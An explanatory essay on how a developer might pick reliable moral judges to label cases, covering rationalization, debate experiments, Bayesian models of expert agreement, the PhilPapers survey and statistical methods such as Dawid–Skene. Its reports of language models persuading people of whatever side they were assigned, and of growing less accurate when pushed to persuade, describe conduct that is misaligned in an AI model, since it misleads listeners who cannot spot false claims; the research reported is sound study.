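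A biased search can still turn up a sound argument, so Schwitzgebel and Ellis have to explain why rationalization is bad. *Rationalization* (2016), a blog post criticizing an earlier discussion of theirs, lists their four reasons: rationalization makes people overconfident, hinders criticism by peers, undermines self-criticism and disrupts cooperative dialogue. According to the post, none of these reasons is especially strong.

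Rationalization seems to do less harm to peer criticism than one might expect if the critics can judge arguments directly. They can refute a bad argument for not flying less whatever led the philosopher to it, and other people can drop the argument even if she doesn't. But novices who rely on indirect justification are assessing the person. They take her arguments as a sign of how she reaches conclusions, and if she is rationalizing, she reached this conclusion before she had the arguments.

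Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, and that this explains why a person thinking alone mostly finds support for what she already believes. People are more demanding when they evaluate someone else's argument. When people disagree but want the right answer, each can argue for one side and leave the others to find the faults. On this view, skill at defending one's own side does no harm as long as someone capable is defending the other.

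Some of their best evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), only about one person in ten solved a puzzle of this kind when working alone, but about three-quarters of small groups did.

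Groups do well on this puzzle because one person who understands it can convince the rest. She only has to ask what would happen if there were an A on the back of the 7, and the others can see that she is right. In the dementia case, the nurse has no such demonstration for people who think that his present happiness matters more than his earlier promise. A discussion could still reveal that someone had misread the document or contradicted himself, but it might also end with everyone accepting the view of whoever was most reluctant to give way.

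### What listeners reward

Moral advice can impress people outside a debate. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

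The title describes the result accurately, since the study measured perceived expertise. A reader who rates advice as correct is comparing it with her own moral opinion or judging how well it is written, and either could lead her to favour the worse adviser. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot has been trained to earn high ratings in a way that Appiah has not. The study is good evidence that either ordinary readers couldn't easily pick out a professional ethicist by the quality of his advice or he isn't better than the model, but it doesn't show which.

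In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which position to defend, from a set balanced between left and right. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The models persuaded people of whatever position they had been assigned, so their success was no sign that the position was correct.

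The researchers also told the models how to argue. Instructions to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to listeners' moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. The researchers then used an AI fact-checker, which they had tested against professional human fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence.

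When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive, which suggests that lying itself doesn't persuade. Persuasiveness seems to depend on the number of claims, and speakers who make too many end up including false ones. This puts a careful expert at a disadvantage. If the ethics consultant leaves out three statistics because she can't confirm them, she will make fewer claims than the coach, and listeners may find her less convincing for that reason.

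Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters and the AI had separate text conversations with members of the public, and the researchers measured how far opinions moved.

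On average, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

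In the same experiments, debating experience added little to persuasiveness. Untrained members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, and people who had done well in an earlier online persuasion contest moved it by 7.2, close to the elite debaters' 8.3. The estimated differences between individuals within each group were also very small. So the developer would find it hard to rank its applicants even by persuasiveness, let alone use persuasiveness to rank their judgment.

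Listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This supports Grundmann's objection to LaBarge's suggestion that novices could recognize experts by their ability to teach. Pupils can tell that they have gained many new beliefs without being able to tell whether those beliefs are knowledge, and Grundmann points out that people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy.

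These experiments were about policy. People probably do better with simple moral claims, since they know more about right and wrong than about government statistics. Hardly any listener would accept that a nurse may steal from a sleeping patient, however many facts the speaker recited. This knowledge is less likely to help with the developer's 200 cases, because the staff have admitted that they don't trust their own opinions about them.

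Some of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found no detectable effect from the human persuaders, while the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If an applicant talks the staff into a label, the staff could at least wait a few weeks and see whether they still accept it. This would bring them closer to the narrator of Nguyen's *Challenger*, who trusts his advisor because the advisor's arguments still seem better after reflection. But the staff might forget a good argument as quickly as a bad one.

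### Debates about questions with known answers

In all of these persuasion experiments, the listener heard only one side. Other researchers have tested what happens when somebody argues back, using questions with known answers so they can check whether the listener picks the correct one.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about long passages that the judges couldn't read in full. In some trials, two people who had read the passage argued for different answers. In others, the judge heard only one of them, who argued for the correct answer half the time. The judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one side.

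Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

The presence of an opponent probably explains why this last result seems to conflict with what Hackenburg and colleagues found. A persuasive speaker alone with a listener can make 37 claims without anyone questioning them. If an equally persuasive speaker argues for the other side, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the one defending the correct answer has more mistakes to expose. Mercier and Sperber would predict this.

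However, debaters in both experiments could quote the passage, and the judges could tell that the quotations were real. In an earlier experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, but selected extracts from the text did. This suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from seeing the evidence, although the experiment had no back-and-forth, so it doesn't show that debate is useless without extracts.

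These figures also don't show whom the developer should trust. The researchers decided which debater would defend the correct answer. Her win gave the judges some evidence about the answer but almost none about her, since she would have defended the other answer if asked. A debate can therefore help people answer one question even if it is useless for deciding whom to trust on the next 199 questions.

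### Debates about moral cases

Some of the benefit should carry over to ethics. In the dementia case, a debater can quote the signed document to someone who has misremembered what it covers, and medical records can settle how often antibiotics work. An opponent can also show, in steps the staff can follow, that an argument for treatment would justify overriding every such document ever signed. A debate on any of these points resembles the reading experiments because a debater can give the judges something to check.

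The comparison with reading comprehension fails when both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what matters more. Nobody can quote a passage that shows how much weight the man's earlier promise deserves. We don't know whether judges of such a debate would be right 84% of the time, half the time, or less often. They could easily do worse than chance if they all shared a prejudice, because the speaker who appealed to it would keep winning. The developer can't assume that the accuracy figure from reading comprehension applies to moral debates, and has no answer key for measuring accuracy there.

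Debates can at least separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the side if each applicant argues for treatment before one panel and against it before another, facing the same outside opponent both times. If the coach wins both debates, the staff should give his victories no weight in choosing a label. If the applicants win eight of ten debates when they argue for treatment and only three of ten when they argue against it, the panels evidently find the case for treatment stronger. That could be because it is stronger, or because the panels were inclined to accept it from the start. Asking the panels for their opinions beforehand would help distinguish these explanations, though an initial opinion may also be correct.

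The developer could also limit each applicant to 150 words and two factual claims per case, and check the claims before anyone reads the argument. The coach would still write better than the nurse, but he couldn't win by making more claims.

After the debates, the staff would do better to record what each applicant contributed than who won. If the nurse mentions the man's terror of needles, and the opposing philosopher admits that she overlooked it and that it matters, the nurse has shown that she notices things a trained opponent missed. The philosopher had a reason to deny it, so her admission is better evidence than a vote from an audience that can't judge the case. It is also some evidence in the philosopher's favour, since she gave up an advantage to be accurate. The coach may never make such an admission, and a panel that counted only wins would reward him for that.

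## When moral experts agree, is that evidence that they are right?

The developer could compare its applicants' labels instead of how well they argue. If the ethics consultant, the economist and one of the philosophers all think the doctors may treat the man with dementia, their agreement seems a better reason to believe it than any one of their opinions alone. How much better depends on how reliable the three are and how likely they are to make the same mistakes.

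### A Bayesian model of agreement

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first expert's opinion. The same rule can show what agreement among several moral experts is worth. Suppose the staff start with a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) of 0.5 that treatment is permissible. Each expert has the same reliability, *r*, which is her chance of giving the correct label, whichever label that is. If *n* experts judge independently and all say "permissible", the staff's credence should become

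*rⁿ* / (*rⁿ* + (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*).

| Reliability of each expert | One expert | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Agreement among three experts who are each right 60% of the time is as strong evidence as the opinion of one expert who is right 77% of the time. If each does no better than chance, their agreement is not evidence either way, and if each does worse than chance, it is evidence against what they say.

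The model therefore applies only if the experts are more reliable than chance and independent of one another. Independence here means that, for someone who already knew the correct answer, learning one expert's verdict would not help predict another's. A novice may be unable to prove that either condition holds in ethics.

But the developer can act on probabilities, so it doesn't need proof. Suppose the staff are 75% confident that the applicants are right 60% of the time on cases like this one, and 25% confident that some common prejudice makes them right only 40% of the time. If three applicants agree, and their judgments are otherwise independent, the staff's credence in the verdict should rise from 50% to 64%. If ten agree, it should rise to 74%. Agreement is therefore useful here, but however many applicants agree, it can't raise the staff's credence above 75%, which was their initial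 confidence that the applicants are right more often than not on such cases.

### Does ordinary moral competence beat a coin?

Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, compares two men who want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and does what then seems right to him, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren asks whether there is any good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's, without trying to prove that it is better.

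People may agree on a moral judgment because they share an emotional reaction, whether or not the judgment is correct. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. Most people think you may divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but that you may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene's brain-imaging research suggests that people judge the cases differently because pushing the man provokes a stronger emotional reaction. Peter Singer thinks this may explain the judgments without giving us reason to believe they are correct.

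Killoren replies that some kinds of emotion may be better guides to right and wrong than others. Open-heart surgery disgusts many people who watch it, but it doesn't seem wrong to them, so the emotion that makes pushing the man seem wrong must be different in some way, and it may be a better guide. He also expects that any process that produces our intuitions will seem to us to work well, because we find the resulting judgments plausible. That makes the process hard to discredit, but it also means that we can't treat the impression that it works well as evidence that it does.

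Nearly everyone gets easy cases right, but they may do worse than chance on hard ones. Suppose someone correctly judges 98% of 900 ordinary cases and 40% of another 100 in which common sense is misleading. She is right 92% of the time overall, but a developer who collects only difficult cases may draw mostly from the 100 she tends to get wrong.

Someone who guesses between two answers will be right about half the time. She will do worse only if something, such as self-interest or custom, biases her towards the wrong answer. The developer can look for such biases, and if it finds none, it has some reason to expect the applicants to do slightly better than chance. However, people find it hard to notice the influence of their own customs. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes a crowd at an eighteenth-century public execution by torture. Its members might have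 agreed almost unanimously that the spectacle was acceptable, and few would have suspected that prejudice explained their agreement.

### When a second opinion counts

Goldman uses a guru with slavish followers to show why independence matters. The followers believe whatever the guru believes, so each of them is exactly as reliable as he is, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them. In Bayesian terms, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the first expert is right by

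P(she agrees | the first is right) / P(she agrees | the first is wrong).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if she agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to agree whether he is right or wrong. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

Agreement can still be evidence when the experts aren't completely independent, though. Suppose the nurse is right 60% of the time, and the aid worker, after talking to her, agrees with 90% of her correct labels and 70% of her incorrect ones. The aid worker's agreement raises the staff's credence in the nurse's label from 0.60 to 0.66, compared with 0.69 if the aid worker had been as reliable as the nurse and had worked alone. Goldman describes this sort of case, in which someone hears an expert's reasons, thinks of objections that the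 expert never considered, and finds that the objections fail.

David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* (2006) that dependent opinions aren't always worthless. He accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and the examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains with a story about cheating in a logic exam. Anna has answered "not-*p*" and Beth and Chad have answered "*p*", but you saw Chad copy Beth. If Chad would have copied anyone, his answer adds nothing. But if he checked some of Beth's work before copying it, his agreement is further evidence for her answer. Even if he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is.

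If a thousand people compared many teachers before choosing a guru, their choice may be some evidence that he is reliable, so not every follower should be dismissed. But they chose him using their own moral judgment, and the evidence is only as good as that judgment. Their choice is also evidence about the guru in general, so a novice who has already taken it into account shouldn't count it again each time the followers repeat one of his opinions.

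Goldman can accept most of this. A follower who checks the guru's reasons, or who would have left a worse guru, is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong, so she isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett is also sympathetic to the idea that she is partly independent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "dependent", and the developer can avoid it by asking how likely one applicant would be to agree with another if the other were wrong.

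Careful thinkers can still fail this test. In Barnett's example, Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should consider the two answers equally likely, because the outsider has learned the results of only two methods. This is true even if the millions are rational and none of them has copied anyone. Similarly, if a thousand utilitarians apply the same version of their theory correctly to the dementia case, their agreement shows what the theory implies, but we could have learned that from any one of them.

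Barnett concludes that when we can predict with certainty that people will agree, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than one of their opinions alone. Goldman thinks we shouldn't assume by default that opinions are independent, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. The developer's two philosophers may have had the same teachers, while the rabbi and the economist probably didn't. Suppose each philosopher is right 70% of the time but they make all the same mistakes, while the rabbi and the economist are each right 65% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The philosophers then have a 70% chance of being right when they agree, compared with 78% for the rabbi and the economist.

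### The membership problem

To count experts' votes, the developer first has to decide who the experts are, which is the question it was trying to answer. Suppose the two philosophers, the ethics consultant and the economist think the doctors may treat the man with dementia, and the other six applicants think they may not. The whole panel opposes treatment six to four. If the developer counts only people who study or work in ethics, the vote is three to none for treatment. If it counts only people who have worked closely with patients or others in distress (say the nurse, the rabbi, the aid worker and the consultant), the vote is three to one against.

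Moral experts may include more people than professional ethicists, the obvious group to count. In *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, Almassi (2019) warns against equating ethics expertise with ethicists' expertise, a contestable assumption behind some scepticism about experts in ethics. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) argued that moral philosophers could be specialist members of a wider expert community of moral decision-makers. On that view, a poll of philosophers would leave out many of the people whose judgments should count. But the wider the community, the more its membership needs defending, and people who disagree about a moral case will often also disagree about who belongs in the community.

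A selector can also create agreement by accident. If the developer drops every applicant who rejects a label its staff feel sure about, the remaining applicants will agree about that label, and will probably agree more often about similar cases. The staff would be wrong to treat this agreement as new evidence, since their own opinions helped to produce it.

### What philosophers agree about

The most recent large survey of philosophers' opinions dates from 2020. PhilPapers, which runs an online index of philosophical work, received complete responses from 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those it approached. Not all the respondents specialised in ethics. The table's figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and count only people who accepted or leaned towards a single answer. Between 1,000 and 1,800 people answered each question.

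| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Push the man off the footbridge? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| First-trimester abortion in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 81% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 19% |
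| Eating animals in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 47% | Impermissible, 40% |

Philosophers agree much less about moral theory. A quarter of respondents chose only virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Another 21% chose only consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 20% chose only deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. The rest combined these theories or gave another answer. Respondents were also divided over whether morality rests on general principles, with 53% leaning towards the view that it does and 32% towards particularism, the view that it does not.

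Large majorities on abortion and capital punishment must therefore include people with different moral theories. This makes their agreement stronger evidence, because a mistake in one theory needn't appear in the others. But philosophers may have reached these verdicts before they had a theory and then interpreted their theories to fit. A shared political outlook could also explain both majorities, since people who defend abortion rights often oppose the death penalty. Two-thirds of the respondents were atheists, and a survey of Catholic theologians would presumably have produced a different result on abortion.

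The near-even split on eating animals shows how badly a simple count can mislead. About 830 philosophers thought it permissible and about 713 thought it impermissible, a difference of 117. In the Bayesian model, if everyone is right 60% of the time and judges independently, each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the odds that eating animals is permissible would be more than a hundred billion billion to one. A 47–40 split doesn't justify that much confidence, so philosophers' opinions are far from independent, or they do almost no better than chance on this question, or both.

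Philosophers also change their minds. According to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, one of the largest shifts among people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys was towards not diverting the trolley. The shift may reflect better arguments or just a change in fashion, and we can't tell which from the survey.

### If experts conflict, many of them are wrong

Disagreement limits how reliable a group can be, even when nobody knows the right answer. Philosophers who gave a straightforward answer about eating animals split 54% to 46%, so at most 54% of them can be right, and only 46% are if the minority view is correct. On abortion, at most 86% can be right.

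The argument from disagreement concludes that moral philosophers disagree too much to count as moral experts. In *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*, Cross (2015) reports that people on both sides of the debate about philosophers' expertise had rejected the argument, and defends a version of it.

The argument is much stronger against philosophers as a group than against individual philosophers. If philosophers were split evenly on each of the developer's 200 cases, they would be right half the time on average, and a philosopher's endorsement would be no reason to accept a label. But one philosopher could still be right about 180 cases while another was right about 20. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, therefore separates the threat to experts' existence from the threat to our ability to identify them. One side of a dispute may be giving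 reliably correct advice, but this doesn't help a novice who can't tell which side it is.

Defenders of moral expertise often explain disagreement by saying that moral questions are complicated and people are biased. Smyth thinks this explanation is too easy. If bias affects everyone, it gives us a reason to doubt our own moral beliefs as well as our opponents'. Unless we can explain why we avoided the mistakes that so many other people made, our success would look like luck. Similarly, someone who trusts one philosopher over another, and says that half the profession must have gone wrong somewhere, also needs some reason to think that this philosopher didn't.

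### Advice from people who disagree

Someone seeking advice can still learn from a divided panel. *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement* considers what to do when moral experts disagree about a practical issue, and one of its themes is partial consensus. Experts who disagree about which option is best may all reject another. The ten applicants disagree about whether the doctors may give antibiotics to the man with dementia, but they might all agree that nobody should hold him down every day to inject the drugs. His daughter could then rule that option out without deciding which applicant to trust.

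Sometimes one option is acceptable to everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether eating animals is permissible, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat something else, so a diner who mainly wants to avoid acting wrongly can do that. In the dementia case, there may be no such option, because some people would object to treating him and others to letting a contented man die. The developer can't choose labels this way either, because if eating animals is permissible, the label "impermissible" is wrong even if the diner could safely act on it.

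Lackey thinks the problem looks worse than it is because philosophers often treat experts as authorities. She has in mind Linda Zagzebski's view that an authority's word should replace your own reasons for belief, because you would be right less often if you sometimes overruled someone more reliable. Lackey objects that a churchgoer who regards his pastor as a moral authority would have to believe the pastor if he said women are morally inferior to men. She also thinks the view can't explain what to do when two authorities disagree, since comparing their evidence would mean weighing the reasons that an authority's word is supposed to replace.

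She argues that we should always treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with our other evidence, as jurors do when each side calls its own expert. Disagreement can then help because it gives us more to consider. A novice who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains the issues clearly, listens well and is open-minded.

This is sensible advice for a patient's family, who have to make the decision themselves and may understand it better after hearing both sides. It helps the developer less, because clear explanation and careful listening don't show who gives the right labels. Treating testimony as evidence doesn't remove the need to know how reliable it is, either. The Bayesian model already treats each verdict as evidence and weights it by the expert's reliability.

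### Agreement about what matters

Experts who disagree about a verdict may agree about which considerations are relevant. Lackey says, for example, that there is no consensus about whether abortion is moral, but most people accept that the central issues include the mother's rights, whether a fetus is a person, and how much we owe to those who depend on us. (The PhilPapers figures suggest that philosophers agree more about early abortion than this implies.) She borrows Goldman's distinction between a field's primary questions, such as whether abortion is permissible, and its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments. Someone could be an expert on the secondary questions even if nobody could show who was right about the primary ones.

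Agreement about considerations is easier for a novice to use because she can often see for herself that something matters once an expert has mentioned it. If nine applicants discuss the document that the man with dementia signed and the tenth doesn't, the staff can ask the tenth applicant whether he overlooked it. But the consultant and the nurse could list the same considerations, weigh them differently and choose opposite labels.

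The list can also have gaps that the experts don't notice. Philosophers' agreement about the central issues in abortion, for instance, may partly reflect their training. The applicants' lists, like their verdicts, are therefore more informative when the applicants come from different backgrounds. The developer can also combine all ten lists and keep an important point that only one applicant noticed. With verdicts, it would have to decide whether the one dissenter was right.

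## Can statistics find the reliable judges without an answer key?

The Bayesian model of agreement takes each expert's reliability as given and calculates how much to believe their verdicts. Statisticians have also done the reverse, estimating each judge's reliability from how often the judges agree. They developed these methods for medical records, anthropological interviews and other material where a correct answer exists but is unknown. The developer already has the data it would need to use them, since ten applicants have labelled the same 200 cases.

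### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose the consultant agrees with the nurse on 74% of the cases and with the economist on 66%, while the nurse agrees with the economist on 62%. We can calculate each person's accuracy from these three figures if every case has one correct label and the three people's verdicts are conditionally independent given that label, as in the Bayesian model.

The calculation is easier with a rescaled measure of accuracy, *d* = 2 × accuracy − 1. Someone who guesses has a *d* of 0, someone who is always right has a *d* of 1, and someone who is always wrong has a *d* of −1. The earlier formula for how often two people agree then becomes

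2 × agreement − 1 = *d*₁*d*₂.

The consultant and the nurse agree on 74% of cases, so their *d* values multiply to 0.48. The product is 0.32 for the consultant and the economist, and 0.24 for the nurse and the economist. To find the consultant's *d*, we multiply the two products that include her and divide by the one that doesn't:

*d*² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Her *d* is therefore 0.8, which makes her 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for the nurse and 70% for the economist.

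But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8. If the consultant is right only 10% of the time, the nurse 20% and the economist 30%, they will agree just as often as before, because people who make the same mistake also agree. More cases wouldn't help, since both sets of accuracies produce the same rates of agreement. To choose between them, we have to assume that the applicants are usually right.

The judges don't all have to be better than chance. If the economist were right only 30% of the time and the other two were right 90% and 80% of the time, he would agree with the first on 34% of cases and with the second on 38%. Agreement below 50% would show that either he or the other two were worse than chance, but not which.

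The developer might try to settle this by adding cases that nearly everyone agrees about. The applicants would get almost all of them right, which seems to favour 90%, 80% and 70% over 10%, 20% and 30%. But this assumes that people who are right about easy cases are usually right about hard ones, which may not be true where common sense misleads them.

Even if all the assumptions hold, each of the three accuracy estimates from 200 cases would typically be off by four to six percentage points, so the developer couldn't be sure that the consultant was better than the nurse.

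### Dawid and Skene's method

Doctors had a similar problem with patient records, because different people can record different answers for the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response isn't available. Their procedure has become a standard way to combine labels from many people. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people's engagement, describes it as a loop:

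1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each case from everyone's labels.
2. Score each person against those estimated labels.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the scoring and weighting until the results stop changing much.

The method can give some applicants much more weight than others. With two equally likely labels, an applicant whom it rates as 90% accurate outweighs five who disagree with her and are each rated 60% accurate, but six such applicants would outweigh her.

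Dawid and Skene also give each judge a separate error rate for each correct answer, which matters when judges are strict or lenient. Suppose an applicant recognizes 95% of impermissible acts but only 65% of permissible ones. If the two kinds of act are equally common, his overall accuracy is 80%, but an act he calls permissible has a 93% chance of being so, while one he calls impermissible has only a 73% chance.

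The loop usually starts from something like a majority vote, so it gives higher scores, and then more influence, to people who voted with the majority. This works well if the majority is usually right. But in the crowd at the public execution that Smyth describes, the method would give the few people who objected the worst scores and count their opinions even less in the next round.

### Cultural consensus theory

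Anthropologists often interview people about subjects that the interviewer doesn't understand. In a study by James Boster, for example, Aguaruna people from the Amazon walked through gardens and named the varieties of manioc growing there. Boster concluded that those who agreed more with others knew more about manioc. They also gave more consistent answers when he asked them again.

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this idea into a mathematical theory. The theory assumes that each person either knows the answer to a question or guesses, and it calls the probability of knowing the answer the person's cultural competence. For yes/no questions without a bias towards either answer, competence is the same as *d*, and the theory uses the same equation as the three-judge calculation. Ten people form 45 pairs, which give 45 equations, and a computer finds the ten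 competences that fit them best.

The theory doesn't allow negative competence, so it rules out the mirror-image solution. That restriction is reasonable for questions about a culture. If nearly all Aguaruna gardeners call a plant by one name, that is its name in their language. The restriction is less reasonable for moral questions, because nearly everyone in a society can accept slavery and be wrong.

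Romney and colleagues tested the method on 40 true/false questions of general knowledge, which they gave to 41 students at a Californian university. They estimated each student's competence from the pattern of agreement alone, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also identified the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong.

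The method did well even with only four students, two strong and two weak, whom the researchers had selected. The strong students had each answered 36 questions correctly, and the method estimated about 38 and 35. The weak students had answered 27 and 25 correctly, and it estimated about 27 and 22. Using these estimates, it recovered 37 of the 40 answers. The estimates separated the strong students from the weak ones, but they also differed for two equally good students, so small differences could mislead a developer choosing the best three of ten.

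### Choosing the people who agree most with others

Someone choosing judges can get much of the benefit without fitting a model. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) calculate how often each person agrees with each of the others, average those rates, and choose the people with the highest averages. They prove that when judgments are independent and the other judges are right more than half the time on average, a more accurate person has a higher expected average. They tested this on four datasets with known answers.

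| Task | Judges | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing melanoma from images | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify good judges, so 200 labels should be plenty if the same holds for moral cases.

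The method worked partly because the good judges gave similar answers while the poor ones made many different mistakes. Poor moral judges may agree with one another more than radiologists who misread mammograms do, because a shared prejudice tends to lead people to the same mistake.

Kurvers and colleagues also separated "kind" cases, which the majority got right, from "wicked" ones, which it got wrong. People with high agreement scores were more accurate only on the kind cases. This is almost inevitable, since anyone who is right about a wicked case disagrees with the majority. The limitation matters a great deal to developers, who may want expert judges mainly for cases that most people get wrong.

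Researchers have already used agreement to choose people for moral labelling. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes how a project trained 27 undergraduates to identify moral sentiments in online comments, then selected five to do most of the work, partly because they agreed with other annotators. The project also encouraged annotators not to ignore their own beliefs in order to agree, since that would hide real differences. An applicant who knows he will be chosen for agreeing with the others has a reason to label each case as he expects them to.

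### What shared schooling does to the estimates

The three-judge calculation goes badly wrong if two of the judges share their mistakes. Suppose the developer's two philosophers had the same teachers. Each is right 80% of the time, but they agree on 95% of cases, compared with 68% if their mistakes were unrelated. The aid worker is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with theirs, so she agrees with each of them on 62% of cases. For each philosopher, the calculation gives

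*d*² = 0.90 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.90,

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 97%. The aid worker comes out at about 63%. The method has mistaken the philosophers' common training for knowledge, and it marks the aid worker down for not sharing it.

The error grows when the method uses these estimates to choose labels. Because it treats the two philosophers as independent judges with 97% accuracy, it calculates a more than 99.9% chance that they are right when they agree. They are right in only about 82% of those cases.

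The developer can't detect the error from the three agreement rates alone, because three equations with three unknowns fit perfectly here. A fourth judge can reveal a problem. Suppose the nurse is also right 70% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. She and the aid worker will agree on 58% of cases, but if both were only 63% accurate, as calculated, they should agree on about 53%. With 200 cases, this five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

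With enough cases, the developer could be confident that some pair shared mistakes, but couldn't tell which pair from the agreement rates alone. The philosophers might be 80% accurate and share mistakes. Or they might be 97% accurate, while the nurse and the aid worker are each 63% accurate and share mistakes instead. Both explanations fit all six rates exactly, so the developer would need other information, such as where the applicants studied, to decide between them.

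Kurvers and colleagues' method can fail in the same way. In their simulations it usually worked even when judgments were correlated, but they warn that it can fail if some groups of judges are more correlated than others. Suppose four of the ten applicants belong to one school of thought, are right 70% of the time and agree with one another in 95% of cases. The other six are right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently. Each member of the school will agree with the other nine applicants 74% of the time on average, and each of the better judges only 70% of the time. A developer that hired the three highest scorers would probably choose only members of the school.

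Judges can make related mistakes even if they have never met, because some cases are harder than others. Romney and colleagues assume that all questions are equally difficult, though they report that the method works well in practice when difficulty varies somewhat. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and three applicants are each right about 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Their real accuracy is 79%, but the three-judge calculation gives 85%, because it treats their frequent agreement on easy cases as a sign of skill on all of them. If the developer cares only about the hard cases, the relevant accuracy is 60%.

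### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method for questions that the majority gets wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The people who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

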